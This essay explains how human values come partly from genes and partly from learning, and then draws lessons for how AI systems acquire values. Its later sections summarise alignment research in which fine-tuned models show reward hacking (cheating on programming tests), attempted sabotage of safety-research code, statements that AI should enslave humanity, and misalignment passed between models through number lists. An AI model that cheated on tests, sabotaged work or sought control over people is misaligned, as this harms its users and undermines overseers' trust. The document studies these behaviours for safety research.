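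An active correlation arises when people choose surroundings that suit their inherited temperament, as when a bold teenager joins a climbing club and makes bold friends. Both kinds of correlation could affect values. One commenter on Byrnes's work gives the example of a person whose genes make them small and weak. Aggressive people are more dangerous to them, so they have reason to become more fearful. Genetic variants that affect muscle growth might then predict how much people value security.

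### The phenotypic null hypothesis

A phenotype is an observable trait, such as height or shyness. Turkheimer's phenotypic null hypothesis is that genetic differences in behaviour are organised in the same way as the behaviour itself. If it is true, genes contribute to the differences between people, but any structure found by studying those genes could also be found by studying their behaviour.

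Personality provides the best evidence that genetic and environmental variation have a similar structure. When psychologists analyse which questionnaire answers go together, they usually find the Big Five traits. Twin researchers can repeat the analysis separately for the genetic and environmental parts of the variation, and Turkheimer reports that both produce the same five traits. Robert Krueger (2000) found that the observed dimensions of personality correlated above 0.95 with their genetic counterparts and at least 0.87 with their environmental ones.

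This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each trait has its own genetically specified circuit. If it did, genetic differences would act on those circuits while experience could affect any mixture of them, so the two kinds of influence should group people's answers differently. Results for Schwartz's values are too rough for a similar test, although the genetic correlations for power roughly follow the circular arrangement of values that he found without using genetic data.

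The hypothesis is a default assumption, and broad questionnaires could easily miss a specific circuit. Turkheimer also predicted that associations between DNA and behaviour would be tiny and would often fail to replicate, because they depend so much on context. He was right about their size, but for personality he seems to have been too pessimistic about replication, since the effects researchers now find in the general population largely reappear in comparisons between siblings.

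His prediction that strong genetic explanations would be rarer for more complex behaviour has held up better. So far, geneticists have a detailed explanation for extreme hunger but none for the wish for power. Turkheimer writes in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that genetic differences have real but not dominant effects on most human behaviour, and that geneticists have made little progress in explaining how those effects arise.

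### Why complex machinery should be the same in everyone

Evolutionary psychologists have a different reason to doubt that heritable differences reveal much about innate mental mechanisms. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue from sexual reproduction. Each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, so children inherit new combinations of genetic variants. A complex mental mechanism needs many genes that work together. If people differed in those genes, reproduction would keep breaking up the combinations that work.

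Suppose that a mechanism works only with particular variants of 20 genes that people inherit independently. The chance that an egg or sperm carries all 20 is

p²⁰,

where p is how common each variant is in the population. If p is 50 per cent, the chance is about one in a million. At 90 per cent it is 12 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 82 per cent. Selection can hardly favour a mechanism that almost never comes together, so each part has to become nearly universal before evolution can add others that depend on it. By the time the mechanism is complex, everyone has it.

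The mechanism's settings can still vary between people. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that all humans share a complex mechanism for regulating aggression, but that genetic differences affect how easily it switches on. Differences in how easily people become aggressive would then be heritable, even though the mechanism itself would have a heritability of zero.

They attribute much of this variation to parasites, which adapt to the proteins that are common among their hosts and so give people with rare proteins an advantage. They compare the result to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house can't move into the brick one, even though the rooms are the same. On this view, many heritable differences in personality are side effects of a defence against disease.

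Selection removes genetic variation as better variants spread, so high heritability is usually a sign that a difference has no evolved function. Tooby and Cosmides therefore advise people seeking complex mental adaptations to look for features that are "inherited, but not heritable".

This weakens Miller's first step. A hardcoded wish for power that natural selection built into everyone could have a heritability of zero, like the number of arms. If genetic differences made the wish easier to trigger in some people than in others, its heritability could be 20 or 40 per cent. The hardcoded-values view is compatible with all of these figures, so a twin study that reports one of them does not support it. Miller knew this argument well. *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* (Penke 2007), which he co-wrote, contrasts the prediction that universal adaptations have zero heritability with the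 finding that nearly every aspect of personality is heritable.

### How complex differences can persist

Selection doesn't always use up variation. In a standard model, two animals compete for food worth V, and losing a fight costs C, which is more than V. Hawks always fight. Doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves. Hawks do well when they are rare, but once they are common they keep injuring one another. The two types do equally well when the proportion of hawks is

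V/C.

If the food adds 2 to an animal's fitness and an injury subtracts 8, a quarter of the animals will be hawks, and selection will restore that proportion whenever it shifts.

Tooby and Cosmides accept that selection can maintain a mixture of social strategies like this. But the model doesn't require hawks and doves to differ genetically, because the balance would be the same if every animal fought a quarter of the time. Animals could also avoid damaging fights altogether if each fought only when it was larger than its opponent. Tooby and Cosmides think a shared mechanism that responds to circumstances will usually do better than a fixed strategy.

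They also allow for genetic switches, in which one gene determines which of two sets of machinery develops. In mammals, for instance, a gene on the Y chromosome normally starts male development, but both sexes carry most of the genes needed to build either one. A switch could make a complex difference heritable even if everyone carried the instructions for both versions.

They are less convincing when they deny that a set of cooperating genes can be inherited as a single unit. Biologists have since found such units, called supergenes, in several species. Clemens Küpper and colleagues (2016) described one in the ruff, a wading bird with three kinds of male. Most males defend small territories where they court females. Others court alongside them without defending a territory, and a few look like females and mate by stealth. About 3.8 million years ago, a stretch of chromosome with roughly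 125 genes flipped. The flipped stretch rarely exchanges DNA with the normal one, so its genes stay together, and different versions of it produce the two rarer kinds of male.

Complex inherited differences are therefore possible in species that reproduce sexually. Humans have reversed stretches of chromosome too, and Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2016) found that two of them are associated with neuroticism. But their effects are tiny, and nobody has found anything in humans like the ruff's supergene. The variants known to affect personality are scattered across the genome, as one would expect if they mostly adjust machinery that all humans share.

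Even small differences in settings may have a function. Penke and his co-authors conclude that heritable differences in personality persist mainly because different temperaments suit different conditions. A bold person may do well when food is scarce and badly when predators are around. In *Are Heritable Individual Differences Just Genetic Noise*, Marco Del Giudice notes that most such traits depend on very many variants, both common and rare, and that those with large effects tend to be rare and recent. Selection against harmful variants evidently shapes this pattern, but he argues that the pattern is also compatible with useful heritable differences. So Tooby and Cosmides may be wrong to treat most heritable differences as noise, but their distinction between a mechanism and its settings doesn't depend on that claim.

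### Why learned values can be heritable

Miller took shard theory to imply that people share the same few reward systems, and that family, culture and media account for the differences in their values. But Pope expected reward circuits to vary, and had guessed that values were about 50 per cent heritable. He replied that shard theory is about how genes can influence values, and doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability. That is a fair answer to Miller, but it also means Pope can't count the twin studies as evidence for his theory.

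Miller's own examples fit well with the view that values are learned. He describes extraverts as people who find company especially rewarding, and aggressive animals as ones that find it rewarding to attack. If genes affect how strong these rewards are, and people learn their values from the rewards, those values will be heritable.

Byrnes goes further in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He argues that learning from innate rewards should make parents' influence small, because parents are poor at controlling what their children find rewarding. If a boy finds it exciting to think defiant thoughts, his brain may reward him for them 3,000 times a day, at the exact moment he has them. His parents might praise him for obedience a few times a day. They can't see his thoughts, so they may praise him just after he has got away with something, and he may not even enjoy the praise.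 (The figure of 3,000 is only meant to show the scale of the difference.)

Parents can still change how a child behaves at home. Byrnes thinks such effects usually fade because people keep learning. As they move house, change jobs and fall in love, they try out new ways of living and settle into those that suit their reward circuits. He cites the change in American attitudes to same-sex marriage as evidence that adults keep learning. Gallup measured support at 27 per cent in 1996 and about 70 per cent in the early 2020s. Some of the increase came from younger people replacing older ones, but many adults must also have changed their minds without any change in their DNA.

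The following toy model shows how heritability could rise with age on this account. It gives a person's value at age t as

v = 0.9ᵗF + (1 − 0.9ᵗ)R + U,

where F is the starting point set by the family, R is the level that best suits the person's reward circuits, and U is individual chance. Each year removes a tenth of the remaining distance between F and R. F, R and U are independent and vary equally across the population, and only R depends on genes.

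| Age | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 23% | 66% |
| 10 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| 20 | 43% | 1% | 56% |
| 30 | 48% | 0% | 52% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is the one Miller thought a learning theory couldn't explain. Genes affect only the reward circuits, which are fixed from birth, and their influence grows because learning takes time. Pope makes the same point about artificial agents that learn from rewards. An untrained agent acts at random, and its behaviour comes to reflect its reward function only as training proceeds. A hardcoded circuit that matured late would also make heritability rise, so a rise is compatible with both views.

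The rise in heritability with age is less certain for values than for intelligence. Kandler, Instinske and Bell found no significant change with age in the heritability of social dominance orientation. Political attitudes fit the model better. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found that family environment increasingly shaped these attitudes throughout adolescence, while genes had little influence. From the early twenties, genes had a sizeable influence among people who had left their parents' home. This is roughly what we would expect if what people find rewarding shapes their attitudes more once they can choose their surroundings.

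### Where families leave a lasting mark

*Heritability* describes several exceptions to the rule that upbringing has little lasting effect. Regional accents often last a lifetime. Shared environment also strongly affects which religion people belong to and, in the United States, which political party they identify with, but has little effect on how liberal or conservative they are. Byrnes suggests that people get a default party from childhood, and that each party is broad enough for them to find a place in it that suits their temperament.

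Parents can also make a child aware of an option that few people ever consider. An average American has about a one in 100,000 chance of living in the small town of Churubusco, Indiana, but somebody who grew up there is far more likely to. Byrnes contrasts this with dishonesty or vanity, which everyone has had many chances to try by adulthood. Honesty should therefore depend less on upbringing than an unusual hobby does. Similarly, broad values such as power and benevolence should depend less on upbringing than the specific causes that people support.

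A commenter on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* doubted that people explore as thoroughly as Byrnes supposes. The commenter argued that there are so many possible ways to live that a person may need more than a lifetime to get from where they start to a better one. If so, parents could have lasting effects by setting where a child starts. The small effects of shared environment suggest that this is uncommon for broad values, at least in the fairly ordinary homes that most twin and adoption studies cover. Those studies provide little evidence about severe neglect, or about ways of raising children that hardly anyone has tried.

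### Whether the effects simply add up

Miller also cites a finding that could count against the learning account. Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies and found that the results for 69 per cent of traits were consistent with purely additive genetic effects. If people learn their values from many interacting rewards, one might expect genetic effects to combine in more complicated ways.

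In *The Heritability of Everything*, Turkheimer objects that this is a weak test, because a small study will pass it almost regardless of its results. He gives the example of 20 pairs of twins with correlations of 0.7 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins. Purely additive effects should make the fraternal correlation at least 0.35. But with 20 pairs, the uncertainty in that correlation is about 0.2, so the researchers couldn't reject the additive model.

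### Heritable structure in the cortex

Miller's fourth step addresses the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. He cites studies from the Human Connectome Project, which maps connections in living brains, and an atlas showing that more than 80 per cent of genes are active in at least one part of the brain. He concludes that genes shape the whole cortex. Byrnes and Pope agree, and claim only that the cortex's fine detail starts out random.

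Byrnes compares the cortex to a convolutional neural network, a type of program often used to process images. Before training, its designers decide which layers connect to each other and set the network up to process nearby parts of a picture together. These designs can differ greatly, and the differences affect what each network learns, but no network can recognise a cat until it has been trained on pictures.

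Scans can't reveal whether the fine detail is random. The Connectome Project's images of connections have a resolution of 1.25 millimetres, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 150 million synapses. Most participants had also been learning for over 20 years. Jan Scholz and colleagues (2009) found that six weeks of juggling practice changed white matter, the brain's long-distance connections. Some of the heritable differences in adult brains may therefore result from heritable differences in what people like to do. A gene that the atlas shows as active in the cortex may be helping a cell to produce energy or repair its membrane.

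### What the data rule out

The twin studies are strong evidence that, within the range of homes studied, parents don't instil most of the differences in people's values. They don't rule out a large effect of culture, because people in the same study usually share a culture.

The genetic data also make it very unlikely that everyone has identical innate machinery for motivation. Heritability alone would not prove this, because people with identical brains at birth could in principle come to hold different values because they differed in looks or strength, as in Jencks's example. But some strains of mice react much more strongly to isolation than others, breeders have produced tame foxes, and mutations in *MC4R* change which foods people want, so it would be strange if human social drives did not also vary genetically.

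Neither result supports the claim that people learn their values without much innate help. Tooby and Cosmides argue that every theory of learning assumes some innate machinery, even if its supporters don't mention it. Their example is the theory that girls learn how to behave as girls by watching their parents. For this to work, a girl must keep track of what each parent does more often, and be inclined to adopt her mother's habits and avoid her father's. Byrnes might answer that children copy the people they admire, but he would then have to explain why girls tend to admire women.

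### Findings that could separate the two views

Larger twin studies will give more precise estimates, but both views are compatible with almost any result. A better test would be to measure innate drives separately, preferably in early childhood, and see whether they account for the genetic influence on a value. For example, researchers could use GWAS-by-subtraction to remove the genetic influences on boldness, sociability and desire for admiration from those on how much people value power. If almost nothing was left, the genetic differences in how much people value power would come from these broader drives. If a lot was left, it might come from a circuit for power, or from a drive the researchers hadn't measured.

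Researchers could also compare the effects of the same variants in different societies. If people learn to want power because those around them admire it, variants that strengthen the desire for admiration should predict a wish for power in some places and a wish for learning or holiness in others. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison for other traits, using data on 35,062 people from seven populations. Pooling the populations did not lower the estimated heritability of height, but it lowered that of schooling by 37 per cent and that of number of children by 75 per cent. Genetic influences on how many children people have evidently depend a great deal on where and when they live. A similar result for the desire for power would fit the learning account well, although evolutionary psychologists could reply that innate mechanisms also respond to local conditions.

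Twin studies and GWAS can detect only circuits that differ between people, so they would miss a circuit for wanting power that everyone shared. But a rare mutation might still break that circuit. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the recombination argument, allows that a single mutation can disable a whole complex mechanism, much as the loss of leptin disables the normal control of hunger. If a circuit for power exists, a few people should therefore lack the wish for power even though their other drives are intact.

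## What this implies for values learned by AI systems

AI developers choose a learning procedure and supply data and rewards rather than writing a system's values in directly, and they find out afterwards what the system tends to do. The alignment problem is the task of making the system's goals match the intended ones. Human values also came from a process that nobody controlled in detail, so people on both sides of the debate about AI cite them as evidence, but they disagree about which part of that process resembles training.

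### Evolution as training, or a lifetime as training

The evolution comparison likens natural selection to training and the human mind to the trained model. Selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well a person's genes spread through their own children and those of their relatives. Yet people use contraception, and men don't pay to become sperm donors. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from this comparison in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training a system hard on an exact goal doesn't make it pursue that goal. If the comparison holds, a powerful AI would want things that merely accompanied success in training, and it would abandon the intended goal once it could get them in other ways.

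Steven Byrnes compares AI training to learning within a human lifetime rather than to evolution. The genome corresponds to the programmers' code, including the learning procedure and the reward, and a person's life corresponds to training. His 2021 essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, uses the example of a program that learns to play *Pac-Man*, in which an inner algorithm chooses the moves and an outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. Natural selection had to discover the brain's learning algorithm by trial and error, whereas programmers write the AI's learning algorithm themselves.

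| Part of AI development | Evolution comparison | Lifetime comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Process that changes the system | Natural selection | Learning within one life |
| What the process changes | The genome | Connections in the brain |
| What the process favours | Spreading one's genes | Thoughts and actions that precede reward |
| Number of cases to study | One human species | Billions of people |
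| Result | People who use contraception | People who care about things they have found rewarding |

Quintin Pope also argued for the lifetime comparison in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). He points out that training adjusts an artificial network's connections directly, as learning adjusts a brain's. Selection can change only the genome, which influences values indirectly. The genome also has far fewer adjustable parts than a network. Even a small language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, about 18 times the genome's raw capacity.

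He adds that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness, because our distant ancestors had no concept of it. None of them could have valued it more than others did, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. They did have concepts of food, pain and other people. By this reasoning, the human failure to pursue fitness is weak evidence about goals that a system can represent while it is being rewarded.

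The lifetime comparison leads to a milder prediction about AI. Pope thinks people's values have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably won't want a future without dogs, even after becoming very powerful. But people don't simply pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a family member. Similarly, a trained model should come to value things related to what its training rewarded, although these could differ from what its developers wanted. Pope says the human case doesn't show that alignment is easy.

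In the discussion of his essay on heritable values, Geoffrey Miller questioned how well people resist easy pleasure, pointing out that billions of them spend hours a day on social media, television and video games. A commenter replied that hardly anyone seeks an electrode in the brain's reward centres, though many people know it is possible. Both observations are consistent with learned values that restrain the pursuit of reward in some situations but not in others.

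Pope roughly estimated that human learning should supply 60 per cent of the evidence about how training shapes an AI's values, and evolution 4 per cent. The other 36 per cent would come from sources such as economics and experiments on AI. He later said he had shifted a good deal of weight towards the experiments.

### How much evolution can tell us

Some researchers also fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. They note that humans went from stone tools to moon landings with little change in their genes. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes this jump to culture. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost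 when the animal died. If people pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers don't let a system make billions of updates and then discard nearly everything it learned, so Pope sees no similar sudden jump for AI to gain by keeping that learning.

Pope also compares ancient and modern people to two separate training runs, with the same starting code and different data. A modern person didn't grow up on the savannah and then move to a city, so modern behaviour is not an example of people trained by evolution in one environment misbehaving in another. One would expect the two runs to produce different values, and the difference is weak evidence about what happens when a single trained model meets new circumstances.

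The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered him in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. If humans had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, he argued, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI, so the opposite result must count for something. In the comments, Pope's reply put the issue in terms of probabilities. Let E be what happened to humans and G the claim that training processes in general produce such outcomes. Then

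odds of G after E = odds of G before E × P(E | G) / P(E | not G).

If E would have been very unlikely without G, then E is strong evidence for G. Pope thinks that evolution's peculiar two-level structure made E almost certain with or without G, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and E is only weak evidence for G.

Mowshowitz is right about which way the evidence points, and Pope is probably right about how strong it is, at least for values. For example, if G starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and E is certain when G is true and 95 per cent likely when G is false, observing E raises the probability of G only to 51 per cent.

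Mowshowitz's other objection is harder to dismiss. He argued that if a person's values depend on the details of what they learn and how, an AI's values will depend on the details of its training, which developers change with every new model. He didn't see why this should reassure anyone. Pope found the complaint baffling, since a system's values have to come from somewhere. But although training determines values, developers can't necessarily predict which values a given kind of training will produce.

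People also disagree about whether evolution failed. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence greatly increased the number of human genes in the world, which is success in evolutionary terms. Byrnes thinks the answer depends on what goal one pretends evolution had. Birth rates in many countries have fallen below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman. It is also unclear whether people replacing DNA with something sturdier would count as a success or a failure.

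Byrnes prefers to imagine a demigod called Ev, who designed the human brain 100,000 years ago. She gave people a powerful learning algorithm and a set of sensible drives, tested them in Africa, and went away. When she returns, she finds people drinking cola, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and sitting indoors exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. This surprises her, even though she wrote every drive herself. Byrnes expects programmers to be surprised in the same way by any AI that can keep inventing new options for itself. So not everyone who accepts the lifetime comparison shares Pope's optimism.

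### Whether developers could copy the human process

Supporters of the inaccessibility argument found it encouraging. If genes can't wire a reward to the concept of another person's welfare, and most people nevertheless come to care about others, then fairly simple rewards and ordinary learning must be enough to produce that concern. A designer who understood the process might not need to find the concept of welfare inside an artificial network either. Alex Turner and Pope urged researchers to study how people come to care about things, much as the Wright brothers studied birds, because every human value has a causal history that researchers could in principle trace. In *Biomimetic alignment*, Miller raised the similar possibility that evolution has already solved a version of the alignment problem between animals' genes and their brains.

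A reader of *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* worried that a second run of evolution could produce creatures as fit as humans but with values we would find terrible. One of Pope's collaborators replied that the two of them wanted to understand how values form during a lifetime and recreate the important part of that process in a machine, rather than repeat evolution and hope for good values.

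That plan requires knowing which part is important. Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit is still speculative. If he is right that it can make an enemy's pain feel good, a copy with one wrong setting could be worse than no copy. The innate machinery could also be as intricate as he thinks, so a designer might have to reproduce many details to get the same result.

The human record is also mixed. The process that produces nurses and vegans also produces torturers, and people who are kind at home may be indifferent to the suffering of strangers. Critics of the plan point out that humans have mostly lived among others of roughly equal power, and that they treat much weaker creatures, such as farm animals, far less well. Pope replies that the variation is useful because researchers can ask why some people come to care about animals. That would help them design a training process, but it wouldn't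 remove the risk of a bad result. When one person in a hundred turns out callous, the other 99 can restrain them, but every copy of a callous model would be callous too.

People's behaviour depends on outside restraints as well as on their values. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain free of the social norms and institutions that constrain human behaviour. A person who values power still has to reckon with voters, courts and the opinion of neighbours. Copying human drives into an AI system without these restraints would copy only part of what makes most people behave tolerably.

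Developers aren't currently trying to copy those drives. They first train a language model to predict text, then reward it for answers that people or automated graders prefer, and for succeeding at tasks such as fixing a program. Nothing in this procedure corresponds to a circuit that responds to a friend's distress. Lacking human drives may also have advantages. *The Selfish Machine* suggests that aliens shaped by natural selection would plausibly share human vices, including a desire for dominance, and describes the optimists' view that AI systems need not inherit them. However, a system without a drive for dominance could still learn that control over people and resources helps it finish its tasks.

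### What developers can do that genes can't

A human genome cannot examine the adult brain and correct it. Evolution has no mechanism for correcting a child's wrong lesson as it is learned, and the next generation starts again from an untrained brain. AI developers can stop training, test the model, inspect its internal activity and change its connections. They can also wait until a concept has formed and then search for it, so the obstacle described by the inaccessibility argument is much smaller for them, provided they find the right concept.

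Language models also learn in a different order from children. A baby feels hunger, pain and comfort long before it understands fairness, whereas a language model is trained on millions of discussions of fairness before it receives its first reward for a helpful answer. Pope argued that humans don't value genetic fitness because they lacked the concept when the rewards arrived. This doesn't apply to a model that already has the concept of honesty, so reward could strengthen honesty itself. But it could equally strengthen the concept of appearing honest, which the model also learned from text, because appearing honest earns the same rewards whenever the grader can't tell the difference.

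Pope thinks current models get their values much more from their data than from their architecture. He expects that changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments, would hardly affect how nice a model was. He is more worried about models that choose or write the data for their own further training, because small shifts could build up over many rounds.

Finally, developers can copy a trained model exactly, train each copy differently and compare the results. This makes it much easier to test in a model than in people whether one trait can change without changing others. Identical twins are the nearest human equivalent, but they don't begin with the same memories or fine brain wiring.

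### Changing one trait in a model

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. They gave two open models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, opposing instructions, for example to be malicious or to be kind, and asked the same questions under both. At each layer of the network, the state of the model is a long list of numbers. The persona vector is the difference between the averages,

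v = mean state with the trait − mean state without it.

Adding a multiple of v to the model's state while it writes,

h′ = h + αv,

strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for each trait.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on smaller sets of examples. Some sets displayed one of the traits, and others contained mistakes in subjects such as medicine or mathematics. The further a model's state moved along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model later tended to show that trait (correlations of 0.76 to 0.97). Movement along the vectors for other traits also predicted it, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. Each vector is therefore partly specific to its trait, but the traits often changed together, and training meant to produce one could produce another.

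Subtracting a vector after training reduced the unwanted trait but tended to lower the model's score on a general knowledge test. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards worked better. The vector already supplied the trait, so the training examples put less pressure on the model's own connections to produce it.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found a much less controlled change in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered requests for code with programs that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original model never gave such answers. On a wider set of questions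 chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

The flawed code alone didn't cause this. In a comparison set, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the model's answers contained the same kind of flaws. Training on this set did not make the model hostile. It evidently matters what a behaviour means in context. Byrnes's account of human learning has a similar feature, since a child rewarded for organising her cousins may learn that she likes helping or that she likes being obeyed. (Betley and colleagues don't draw this comparison.)

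Other groups have reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found it in training closer to what companies do. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests later attempted sabotage in 12 per cent of trials when asked to write code for safety research. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the models still cheated.

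These broad changes somewhat resemble pleiotropy, but the comparison is a loose inference. A genetic variant often has several effects because one protein has many functions, whereas a fine-tuned model probably changes broadly because it has learned from human text that people who deceive in one way tend to be bad in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), supports this explanation. It reports a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that was associated with morally dubious characters in the model's training text. Strengthening this pattern made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

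The broad change isn't inevitable. Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine by adding a penalty whenever its answers on other subjects changed. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned. General misalignment also fitted the examples with a smaller change to the network, which may be why training produces it first. Keeping the effect narrow required someone to specify what should stay the same. GWAS-by-subtraction has the same weakness, since it holds constant only the traits that researchers thought to measure.

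Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) showed how to separate two traits that always occur together in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was absent. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put little pressure on the model to use it by default.

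These experiments show that developers can alter a fairly abstract trait in a model more selectively than anyone has altered a human value. But the tests cover a limited number of questions, another model usually does the scoring, and most of the models tested are small or have since been replaced by far more capable ones. Altering a trait that looks isolated on such a test could still have side effects nobody checked for.

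### Passing a trait between models

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything except plain numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

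Misalignment spread in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that had become broadly misaligned, the copy gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass the preference to a model from another family. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, and these two apparently began from the same initial network. A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why this matters. Suppose that a teacher and a student start with identical connections and that training changes the teacher's by a small amount t. The student then takes one step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on some examples. If J describes how those outputs respond to small changes in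 each connection, the student's own change is

s = αJᵀJt, so t · s = α|Jt|² ≥ 0.

The student can't move away from the teacher, and usually moves a little closer, whatever the examples are about. If the student starts from a different network, matching the same outputs requires different changes, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues' result illustrates a point from the inaccessibility argument, though they don't relate it to genes. A change to particular connections has the same effect only in networks where those connections do the same job. That is true of two copies of a trained model but not of two human brains, at least for learned concepts. A developer can therefore copy an adjustment from one copy of a model to another.

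Later work found the effect in other models and also found limits. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Simon Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the effect to a small number of places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving those places out of the training mostly prevented the transfer, and rewording the prompts usually did too. The preference for owls is also a modest trait, and choosing owls in 60 per cent of answers to one kind of question doesn't show that the student has acquired a lasting value.

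### Why heritability figures don't carry over

Heritability estimates for human values are not evidence of how a particular AI model acquired its values. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the share of the differences between models that is associated with their starting networks. Even with the same learning procedure, that share would be zero if a company fine-tuned 100 copies of one model on different data, and 100 per cent if it trained 100 different starting networks on identical data in the same order.

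Twin studies also don't show that training data hardly matter. Growing up in the same home explains little of the variation in people's values, whereas Pope thinks data matter far more than architecture for a model's values. Both can be true because ordinary homes in one country resemble each other, while children differ in their innate drives. But developers can use data ranging from bad medical advice to lessons from a patient tutor, and many of their models share nearly the same architecture and learning rule.

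Studies of how drives and learning interact in the brain are more relevant, because some of the same principles may apply to artificial learners, but even these studies can only suggest what to test. A developer who wants to know why a model seeks control over its users can take a saved copy from before the behaviour appeared, repeat the training with one reward removed, and see whether the behaviour returns.
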